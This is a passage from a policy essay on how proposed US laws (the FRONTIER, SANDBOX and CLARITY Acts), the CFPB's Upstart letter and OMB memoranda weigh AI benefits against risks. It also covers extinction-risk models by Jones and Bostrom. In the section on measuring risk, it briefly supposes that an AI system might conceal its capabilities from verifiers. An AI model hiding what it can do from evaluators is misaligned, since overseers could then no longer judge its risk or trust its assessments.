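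The developer hires the verifiers, so it presumably also pays them. The bill forbids a developer from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result of the audit, but it has no such ban for verifiers, even though they make the more difficult judgement. The Commerce Department must write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, and could include a similar ban in them. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the verifiers were really independent.

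Verifiers would be hard to sue. If a catastrophic risk from a model they assessed materialises, they are immune from claims for the resulting losses if they held a licence at the time of the assessment. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from a verifier that had carelessly assessed the model involved. Without this immunity, few firms would take on the work, because one mistake could cost them billions. But immunity also removes an ordinary reason to be careful, leaving the threat of losing the licence as the main one.

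The public would see only part of the assessment reports. Reports and supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets Americans request government records. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and could remove trade secrets, details of its safeguards and anything that might endanger public safety. State attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction. The bill's list of required report contents does not mention benefits, so a report would show how a verifier valued them only if the verifier chose to include that.

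Failing the test would carry no penalty of its own. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it planned to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. Fines of up to $1 million a day would apply to companies that fail to hire a verifier, withhold access, miss the reporting deadlines or mislead the government. The Commerce Department could require some corrective action through rulemaking, but the Act itself would not require a company to hold back a model whose risks exceeded its benefits.

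### Emergency orders leave benefits out

Under a separate power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The Secretary does not weigh the model's benefits in making this finding. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal requires a new finding. A company that defies an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

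The Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, so a Secretary worried about lost jobs or research could decline. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* notes that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on this ground, a limit that would also apply to the President.

The benefits test also affects which cases reach the Secretary. A verifier must refer a model within 72 hours if the model fails to achieve acceptable mitigation "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, a verifier that found an imminent risk but thought the benefits outweighed it would have no duty to refer the model. The drafters may not have intended this. They could fix it by making imminent risk alone the trigger for referral, as it already is for the order.

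### The case for the bill, and the objection about who decides

Supporters like the bill partly because it leaves so much open. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the strongest proposal Congress has produced on frontier AI. He argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, whereas verifiers can change their methods as models change. Competition would also help, because a verifier known for slow or incompetent work would lose clients. One that did biased or shoddy work could lose its licence. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

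Rep. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, promised that it would protect against catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Subramanyam, another sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass this Congress.

King also wants either threshold alone to trigger the heavier duties, because a research company with no revenue could otherwise spend far more than $10 billion and stay out of the top tier. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is a drawback if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

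Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, objects to the benefits test. ARI's president, Brad Carson, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis on whether releasing a high-risk model is acceptable, although they have a strong incentive to release it. He credits the bill with letting the government halt a release afterwards.

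Carson's description is right for large developers, since only the developer applies the test. It is less complete for very large developers, whose verifiers would apply the test to their precautions. But the company still decides whether to release a model, and it picks the verifier. King's argument from competition seems weaker here than he suggests. Developers want a competent verifier, but between two competent ones they may well prefer the one that values benefits more generously. The Under Secretary could prevent this by licensing only verifiers that use a common method for valuing benefits.

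ARI also points out that the bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports immediately, while verification would begin much later. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so the first assessments might be 18 months away even if Commerce met its deadline.

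### What the test yields with numbers in it

Suppose a model is worth $50 billion a year to its users. That equals 5,000 lives at $10 million per statistical life, the usual American conversion. The model would pass the test with a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing just under 500,000 people, but would fail with more than about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive.

Economists who assume larger benefits accept much larger risks of extinction. In the best-known attempt to calculate this trade-off, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford asked how long a society should keep using a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024.

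In the simple model, a planner chooses how many years to use AI. As the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2025) summarises it, the planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption. In the standard illustration, each year of use brings 10 per cent growth in consumption and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. After *T* years, consumption is e^(0.1*T*) times today's level, and the probability of survival is e^(−0.01*T*).

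The utility function turns consumption into well-being:

*u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)*

Here *c* is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and death counts as zero. The constant *ū* sets how good it is to be alive. The parameter *γ* measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

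Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the gain from 10 per cent more consumption outweighs a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. That holds while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because 10 per cent is ten times 1 per cent. In the United States today, a statistical life valued at $10 million and spread over 40 remaining years comes to $250,000 a year, about six times what a typical person consumes. This ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

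How soon that happens depends on *γ*.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of AI use | Final income, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

A society with *γ* at 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for enormous wealth, but with *γ* at 2 it would stop taking the risk after less than five years. The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2 and the ratio at 6, life today scores 6 and life with infinite wealth scores 7, so no amount of wealth can raise well-being by more than a sixth, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

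The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 1 per cent, the planner may be right to use AI for 40 years, depending on *γ*. If it is 2 per cent, society should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so the planner should not use AI at all, whatever the value of *γ*.

Jones also considers non-monetary benefits. If AI cured diseases, people would gain years of life, and extra years do not lose value the way extra cars do. The next table shows the largest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting in return for growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2. The calculations use the same utility functions and discount future well-being by 2 per cent a year, half for impatience and half because people die. The last column assumes that AI also cuts the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, which raises life expectancy from 100 years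 to 200.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% |

As before, the extra money barely raises the risk that more cautious societies would accept. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk to more than a quarter, and almost none of that depends on *γ*. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2 per cent to 1.5, which makes the future worth a third more, enough on its own to justify a 25 per cent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, too, promises of medical benefits would justify more risk than promises of economic ones.

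The 27 per cent figure is not an estimate of the risk society ought to take, because the calculation assumes that AI would double lifespans and that the only alternative is to go without it forever. It also leaves out everyone born later.

Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a reply to Jones, summarises the model for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and extends it to cases where society can pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected the code behind the table of optimal pauses, which had found a local optimum, the best among similar options, and missed better ones. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases. This was a minor bug in a forum post, but a verifier's confidential spreadsheet might contain a similar one that outsiders could not find.

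Jones has since asked how much we should spend to reduce AI's existential risk, in a paper listed on the slides for Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. By that measure, much safety work would be worth its cost even on a model whose benefits already outweighed its risks. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not include a comparison of the cost of safety work with the value of the risk it removes.

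### Bostrom's argument about timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached an even more permissive figure in a 2026 paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence". He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without radically better medicine.

The basic calculation includes only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced their risk of death to that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then increase their average life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

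This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. The cutoff would fall to 50 per cent if superintelligence added only 40 years to the average person's life, and to 20 per cent if it added ten. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations. Someone who cares whether humanity continues would reject the 97 per cent figure even if every medical assumption behind it were correct.

Even by Bostrom's reasoning, waiting may be best. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay deprives at most that share of people of their chance at a very long life. If the year's safety work reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would save more people than it harmed. In Bostrom's fuller models, where safety improves over time, it is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use. He also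 warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A developer deciding whether to release a model in March can usually release it in June instead, with better safeguards. Comparing those two options is more useful than the FRONTIER Act's test, which is only whether the March version does more good than harm. A very beneficial model could easily pass that test in March even if three more months of work would halve its risk.

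### Measuring the risk

To apply the test, a verifier needs at least a rough probability for each kind of catastrophe and some idea of how much risk is too much. Developers' own safety frameworks are the obvious place to look for both, because the bill would have verifiers assess them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

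Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could measure. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors. If every company does that, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own commitment.

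Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, and their criteria build on a model framework that SaferAI staff helped to write, so the low scores partly measure how far companies are from the researchers' own ideal. They scored companies' written policies, which companies have since revised, and actual practice can be better or worse than what is written. But the finding about tolerances hardly depends on the scoring, and a verifier can't check whether a company stayed within a limit it never stated.

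Copying the industry's best practices would not solve the problem. A company that matched the highest score any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion would get 75 per cent for risk governance but only 28 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but may need methods still in development to analyse the risks of frontier AI.

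Most of the companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, and a verifier can't put a probability on a danger it doesn't know about. Even a known danger may be hard to detect because an AI system might conceal what it can do, so a verifier with full access to a company's records could still underestimate the risk.

A common argument that a model poses little risk is that it lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe. But a model that is safe because it can't do much will usually offer smaller benefits too. As models become more capable, this argument will get weaker and developers will have more benefits to claim.

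### Measuring the benefits

Benefits should be easier to measure, since researchers can give an AI product to some people and not others and compare the results. But a trial shows what happened in one setting, and people use a general-purpose model in many. An AI tutor might raise maths scores when a teacher leads the class through exercises with it, but lower them when students working alone use it to avoid doing an assignment.

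The benefits test is hard to apply to such a model because its educational effect depends on how people use it, which the developer mostly doesn't control and can't know before release. As a simplified example, suppose students who use the tutor in class gain two points on a test and students who use it alone lose three. Education would then count as a net benefit only if more than 60 per cent of users were in class. A trial conducted only in classrooms would show a two-point gain even if most students later used the tutor alone and the overall effect was negative.

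Tutoring is also among the easier benefits to study, because schools already test their students and a trial can finish within a year. Nobody can run a trial of a model's effect on drug discovery before the model is released, and it will be long out of date by the time the drugs reach patients. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own methods for assessing such benefits when it applied for a licence. One verifier might count only benefits measured in a trial, while another might accept a developer's forecast of cured diseases. The same model could then fail with the first verifier and pass with the second, and the developer would choose which one to use.

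## Federal waivers for AI products in the SANDBOX Act and the Upstart letter

The FRONTIER Act would apply its benefits test to the largest AI developers and only to catastrophic risks. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would apply a similar test to almost every federal regulation and to any company whose product contains AI. Companies would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for temporary waivers. Because the bill is only a proposal, the best evidence on how such a bargain might turn out comes from a smaller one that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made with the AI lender Upstart in 2017.

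### What an applicant would have to show

Suppose a federal agency had a rule requiring the four-month weapons test from the earlier example, and the developer wanted to skip it. Under the bill, the developer would confirm that it had a business in the United States or planned to set one up. It would also disclose any criminal convictions of its senior managers, name each rule it wanted waived or modified, and explain why it needed the relief. The bill's text appears in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents.

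One application could name any number of rules from any number of federal agencies. The programme would cover guidance, bulletins and lists of frequently asked questions, as well as rules that Congress had expressly ordered an agency to write. It would not cover duties that Congress wrote directly into a statute, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*. If the FRONTIER Act became law, for example, a company could seek relief from the Commerce Department's rules on what a safety framework must contain, but not from the Act's own requirements. The programme would not cover state laws either, though the White House office would accept joint applications with states that run similar programmes, such as Utah.

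The bill defines an AI product just as broadly, as anything that uses AI "in whole or in part", and a separate definition covers business models and production methods that do the same. A meat-packing plant that uses AI to schedule its production line could at least apply for a waiver to run the line faster than food-safety rules allow. It would have to explain why it needed the waiver, but the bill does not require the waived rule to relate to AI.

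The applicant must then describe how its product would do one of five things: benefit consumers, make the applicant's own business more efficient, expand economic opportunities, create jobs, or further AI innovation. The second option makes this requirement almost meaningless, because nearly any company that finds a rule expensive could describe avoiding it as greater efficiency. If the weapons test costs $20 million, for example, the developer could cite the $20 million it would save by skipping the test.

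It should be harder to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency would weigh the benefits against risks to health and safety, risks of "economic damage", and risks of unfair or deceptive trade practices. But the bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A delivery robot denting a parked car would count, but a trading program emptying someone's retirement account apparently would not, unless the company had also treated the customer unfairly or deceptively. Losses to other businesses would not count either. The bill has no separate category for privacy, discrimination or the stability of the banking system.

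The definition of a health and safety risk is a bigger problem for dangerous AI models. It covers a risk that is "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on someone's health. A strict reading would exclude a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, because the attack is unlikely. The agency would then have no deaths to weigh against the developer's $20 million. A court might read the phrase as describing the kind of harm rather than its probability, but Congress could settle the question by deleting "likely".

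### Who decides, and how quickly

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send the application to each agency whose rules it names | White House office | 14 days |
| Grant or deny the waiver | Agency | 90 days, with one possible extension of 30 |
| Revise an application that the agency would accept with changes | Applicant | 60 days |
| Review the revised application | Agency | 60 days |
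| Decide an appeal against a denial | White House office | 60 days |
| Provide the written agreement that brings the waiver into force | White House office | 45 days |

An uncontested application could take up to 149 days, or 179 if the agency used its extension. The weapons test takes four months, so the developer might finish testing its first model before it received the waiver. The waiver would then be useful mainly for models the developer released over the following two years.

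Each agency would decide whether to waive its own regulations after consulting companies and technical experts. The White House office would take public comments on its general criteria for judging risk, but the bill does not require public comment on individual applications.

If an agency misses its deadline, the office's Director must presume that the agency does not object and "may proceed with the application". The Director would still have to act, so Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, slightly overstates the effect when it describes this as an automatic waiver. The difference may be small in practice, because the Director's office exists partly to promote new technology and the agency would have offered no reason to refuse.

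An agency would have to write more to refuse a waiver than to grant one. To refuse, it must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why neither a partial approval nor a revised application would solve the problem. To approve, it only has to list the foreseeable risks and describe how the applicant will reduce them and what will protect consumers. Because the record of the decision does not have to include the benefits, an agency could find that they outweighed the risks without publishing an estimate of them or checking the applicant's.

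An applicant whose request was denied could appeal to the Director, who could approve the waiver after deciding that the appeal addressed the agency's concerns. Agencies sometimes defend rules that have outlived their purpose, and an outside review might catch that. But the Director's staff would know much less about aircraft or medicines than the officials they overruled, and the bill offers no similar appeal to a patients' group or trade union that opposes an approval. Opponents could challenge an agency's decision in court, because the bill treats it as final for that purpose. The bill's list of final decisions does not clearly include the Director's reversal of a denial, although a court might review one anyway.

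The Director could also apply for waivers that no company had requested, if the Director believed they would advance the use of AI in the United States. Once the agency agreed, the office would publish the waiver and any company could apply to use it. If the agency refused, the Director would write a reply to its objections and decide whether that reply was good enough. Such a waiver could nearly suspend a rule for every company that wanted to avoid it.

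### What happens during the waiver

The waiver takes effect when the company signs an agreement with the Director and the agency on how it will reduce the risks. While the company complies, the government can't enforce the waived rules against it or fine it for breaking them. Consumers keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages. But these suits could become harder to win, because an injured person often tries to prove carelessness by showing that the company broke a safety rule, and a company with a waiver would not have broken the waived rule.

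Before selling the product, the company must post a public notice that the product may not work as intended and may expose customers to certain risks. The company has 72 hours to tell the Director and the agency about any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair practice. It would not have to report a near miss, because the duty covers only incidents that result in harm, even though near misses are the most useful warnings an agency could get for a weapons test.

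A waiver lasts two years, and the company can ask for up to four renewals, for a total of ten years. The Director "shall grant" each renewal unless the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach, or circumstances have changed so much that it needs to file a new or amended application. Failing to deliver the promised benefit is not a ground for refusal. A company that promised 500 jobs and created none could keep its waiver for a decade, unless the Director treated the missing jobs as a change of circumstances. The agency that issued the rule has no say in renewals.

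The Director can revoke a waiver only if the company breaks the agreement, and must first give it at least 30 days to correct the problem. A company that follows its agreement could therefore keep its waiver even if it turns out to be hurting people. The bill does not provide for a clause that stops sales after a certain number of injuries, for example, so an agency worried about this would have to insist on one in the agreement.

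Companies would report to the Director near the start, middle and end of each waiver. They would say how many consumers used the product, what went wrong and what benefits followed, with "studies, surveys, financial benefits" or other measures where these exist. The bill sets no baseline for measuring the benefits, so a company could report that it had hired 500 people even if it would have hired 450 of them without the waiver.

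### From waivers to repeal

Cruz argued for the bill at a Senate hearing on the day he introduced it. In remarks published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he said that outdated federal rules were holding back AI, that the United States was in a race with China, and that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs room to build within limits. His first argument is the strongest. For example, a rule might require a human inspector to examine every X-ray of a pipeline weld even though a model finds more cracks than inspectors do. Changing the rule could take years, and it would make pipelines less safe in the meantime. A supervised waiver would be sensible in that case, and it would pass an equal-safety test as easily as it would pass Cruz's test.

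Cruz also said that a sandbox "is NOT a free pass", because people using AI would have to follow the same laws as everyone else. That is true of statutes and of negligence and contract law, but it can't be true of the waived rules, since a waiver is meant to let one company do what the rules forbid its competitors to do.

The bill is also supposed to produce evidence about which rules are needed. Each year the Director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress would consider the list under faster procedures than usual. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, compares this to clinical trials, arguing that sandboxes could show which rules protect consumers and which merely get in the way.

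This might work for common and visible harms. If a rule prevents billing errors, two years without it should be enough to show whether errors increase. But drug trials have a comparison group and measures chosen in advance, and the bill requires neither. The effect of a waiver on rare disasters is even harder to measure. Suppose a rule prevents an accident that would otherwise strike each company once in a thousand years on average. If ten companies operated without the rule for two years, the chance of no accident would be 98 per cent. Even after ten years, it would be about 90 per cent. The Director could then truthfully report that every company had operated safely, but Congress would have learned almost nothing about whether the rule was necessary. The Director may also list a rule for repeal "for any reason", even without evidence from the waivers.

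Critics think the bill's real purpose is repeal. Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, call the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026). The bill's definitions support this reading, because most large companies now use AI somewhere in their business. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, says many of the bill's details favour applicants.

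James Goodwin, policy director of the Center for Progressive Reform, worries more about favouritism. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, he argues that the White House could give exemptions to individual businesses as political favours, with little transparency. The criticism about transparency is somewhat unfair, since the Director would have to give Congress the name of every company with a waiver and all the materials related to the programme. But Congress would get them once a year, after the companies had begun selling their products. The risk of favouritism is real because a waiver is worth most to a company whose competitors don't have one.

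The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Cruz introduced it. There had been no further action by May 2026, according to *S. 2750* (2025), a page on the legislation-tracking service LegisLetter.

### AI labs in a cryptocurrency bill

A narrower version of the idea got closer to a vote. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, or CLARITY Act, would mainly regulate cryptocurrency. The Senate Banking Committee approved it 15 to 9 in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text* (2026). The text Republicans released on July 22 added a section on "AI Innovation Labs", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026).

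Six financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, would each set up a lab. A bank or other regulated company could ask its regulator to waive or modify a regulation for an AI test project. The company would have to propose another way of complying with the regulation, which makes this approach closer to an equal-safety test than Cruz's bill.

The company would have to show that its project serves the public interest, improves access to financial products, or promotes consumer protection. It would also have to show that the project brings a business benefit, such as greater efficiency or more innovation, does not threaten the financial system or national security, and is consistent with the purposes of money-laundering law. Consumer protection is only one of three ways to meet the first condition, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as a safeguard that applicants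 must maintain. A project that widened access to loans would meet that condition without protecting borrowers any better. The company would have to explain how it would manage the project's risks, but the regulator would not weigh the harm to customers against the benefits.

The regulator must approve any application that "more likely than not" meets these standards. If it saw a 40 per cent chance of a project endangering the financial system, it would apparently have to let the project go ahead, although it could limit the project's size. The regulator has 120 days to decide and can take another 120. If it has not decided by then, the project is approved automatically, which is the outcome Public Citizen feared from the SANDBOX Act. The regulator could later ask a court to stop a project that presented an immediate danger to consumers or a risk to financial markets.

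Another section of the same bill sets firmer limits. It creates a sandbox for novel financial products at the two agencies that regulate securities and commodities trading. Only companies with at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue could join, and none could raise or commit more than $20 million of other people's money. Each agency could approve up to 20 projects a year. A company could stay for two years, and for a third only if it was making demonstrable progress towards a goal set in its application. The AI labs have no such caps. The largest bank in the country could apply and would propose its own limits. Projects in the labs would have to last at least a year, but the bill sets no maximum.

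Seventy-eight civil rights, labour and consumer organisations wrote to Senate leaders on July 31 to oppose the labs. In the letter, Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), they accept that AI can cut costs, catch fraud and widen access to financial services, but argue that banks already use it within existing law and need no exemption. They also warn that AI lending systems tend to amplify discrimination, and they call the threshold for approval "woefully low".

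The coalition overstates the risk when it warns of "full waivers" of civil rights and consumer protection laws, because the labs could waive only regulations, not the laws themselves. Those waivers could still weaken a borrower's protections. A lender could not escape the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, but it could ask the CFPB to waive parts of Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act. Regulators would publish yearly findings on the projects without naming the companies, so a rejected borrower might never learn that the lender was running one.

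On September 15, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the CLARITY Act, which needed 60 votes to proceed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

### The Upstart letter

The CFPB had already tried something similar with Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Its model considered applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. This might help a young graduate who had never borrowed money, but it might also disadvantage Black applicants if, for example, the model favoured colleges that few of them had attended. A lender can face a discrimination claim over such effects even if its model never uses race.

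In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. The agency's staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. In return, Upstart agreed to share data on its applications and lending decisions, and to study how its model affected access to credit.

The letter gave Upstart less than a waiver would have. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still applied to the company, rejected applicants could still sue, and the CFPB could withdraw the letter. The law exists to give people fair access to loans, so the benefit was also closer to its purpose than the jobs or efficiency savings that would count under the SANDBOX Act.

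The CFPB published the results in August 2019. Upstart had calculated them itself by comparing its model with a hypothetical one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 per cent lower in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 20 per cent to 16.8 per cent. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 per cent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The CFPB said the comparison showed no disparities requiring further analysis under the company's compliance plan.

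These are large gains, but they don't show that the model treated different groups equally. Suppose the traditional model approved 50 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants. If approvals rose by 27 per cent in both groups, the rates would become 63.5 and 38.1 per cent. More people in both groups would get loans, but the gap between the approval rates would grow from 20 percentage points to about 25.

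The figures compare Upstart's model with a hypothetical one, so they also don't measure what the letter achieved. Upstart was already lending with its own model before 2017. To credit the letter with the extra loans, the CFPB would have had to show that Upstart would otherwise have dropped the model or lent less. Some applicants whom the hypothetical model rejected might also have borrowed from another lender. The letter's clearest benefit was the data, which the CFPB might not otherwise have had. Even so, Upstart had to compare its results with a stated baseline, which is more than the SANDBOX Act would require of a company with a waiver.

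The discrimination complaints came from outside the agency. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published "Educational Redlining". The group had requested quotes from Upstart for made-up applicants who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black college, would have paid nearly $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the findings. Quotes for a few made-up applicants can show that the college affected the price, but not how the model treated Black borrowers overall.

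Answering that question required access to the model. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending as an independent monitor. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. The 2019 study had instead compared Upstart's model with a traditional one. Both findings can be true, because a model can approve more people in every group and still leave a large gap between groups.

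The monitor also looked for a version of the model with a smaller gap and found one that it thought might be workable. When it published its final report in March 2024, the monitor and Upstart still had not agreed on how much predictive accuracy the company should have to give up for a fairer result. The CFPB had not settled this in its letter either, although this was the main choice between a commercial benefit and the protection the law was meant to provide.

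The letter had long since ended by then. The CFPB had issued Upstart a new three-year letter in November 2020, but in 2022 the company told the agency that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model, and the CFPB needed time to review them. Upstart asked to give up the letter so that it could make the changes without waiting, and the CFPB ended it in June 2022. Three months later the agency ended its entire policy on no-action letters, having concluded that the policy did not do enough to encourage innovation that benefited consumers.

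## Waiver clauses in US agency rules and the EU AI Act

The SANDBOX Act is still a bill, but US agencies can already waive safety requirements for AI they use themselves. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created this power under President Biden and kept it under President Trump. The European Union's AI Act has narrower exemptions for companies and public bodies. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's main safety requirements for everyone, which relaxed them far more than those exemptions could.

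### One waiver test in two memoranda

OMB's memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required agencies to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or else stop using it. In April 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which requires seven practices for "high-impact" AI: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a chance to appeal, and a way for the public to give feedback.

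Both memoranda allow an agency's chief AI officer to waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, and they set out the test in identical words. After assessing the risks of that system in its context, the officer must find in writing either that meeting the requirement would "increase risks to safety or rights overall" or that it would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical operations.

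Under the first ground, an officer compares the risk of applying a requirement with the risk of waiving it. For example, a veterans' hospital might have to switch off a model that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis for a month to complete an impact assessment. The officer could waive the assessment if the missed warnings would do more harm than the errors the assessment might catch. This ground resembles the clause in nuclear law that lets a safety gain make up for a safety loss, but it also covers rights, so an officer might argue that a gain in safety outweighs a loss of privacy.

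The second ground requires no such comparison. An agency with too few staff to hear appeals against an AI system's decisions could argue that the appeals requirement was delaying critical work. The officer would still have to assess the risk, but the test sets no upper limit on it, unlike the nuclear regulator's ban on "undue risk". Fewer kinds of benefit count than under the SANDBOX Act, since jobs and economic growth are not agency operations.

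The chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver after coordinating with other officials, and cannot delegate the decision. The agency must send OMB its reasons and evidence within 30 days, but does not need OMB's approval. Under the 2025 memorandum, the officer is also expected to "champion their agency's AI goals", and the officer had a similar double role under the 2024 memorandum. The officer is therefore responsible for removing barriers to AI while also deciding whether a safeguard is an unacceptable barrier.

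Neither memorandum sets an expiry date for waivers. The officer must certify each year that a waiver is still valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly, and can revoke it at any time. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, or state that they have no waivers.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* set April 3, 2026 as the deadline for publishing the summaries. An agency that has grounds to keep systems out of its public inventory can instead publish how many of those systems have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each. The Defense Department must report its waivers but does not have to publish an inventory of its AI. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both requirements.

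### Easier ways out

The 2025 memorandum left the waiver test alone but changed the other ways an agency could avoid the practices.

| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a use on OMB's list of presumed risks does not qualify | The chief AI officer decides after a documented risk assessment and tells OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official" decides and notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
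| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if they are limited in size and length and the chief AI officer certifies them |
| Extra time | OMB can grant one extension of up to a year | Every agency gets 365 days, with no extension clause |
| Weighing benefits | Agencies should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks | Agencies record the expected benefits, and an official signs to accept the risk |

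The 2024 memorandum treated benefits as an additional requirement. An agency that completed every safety practice could still have to give up a system whose benefits were too small, and large benefits did not excuse a skipped test. The FRONTIER Act would instead allow a model's benefits to make weak precautions acceptable.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the seven practices or stop using the AI. The news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Most agencies' inventories did not mention waivers. A few agencies listed a waiver as an option but never used one.

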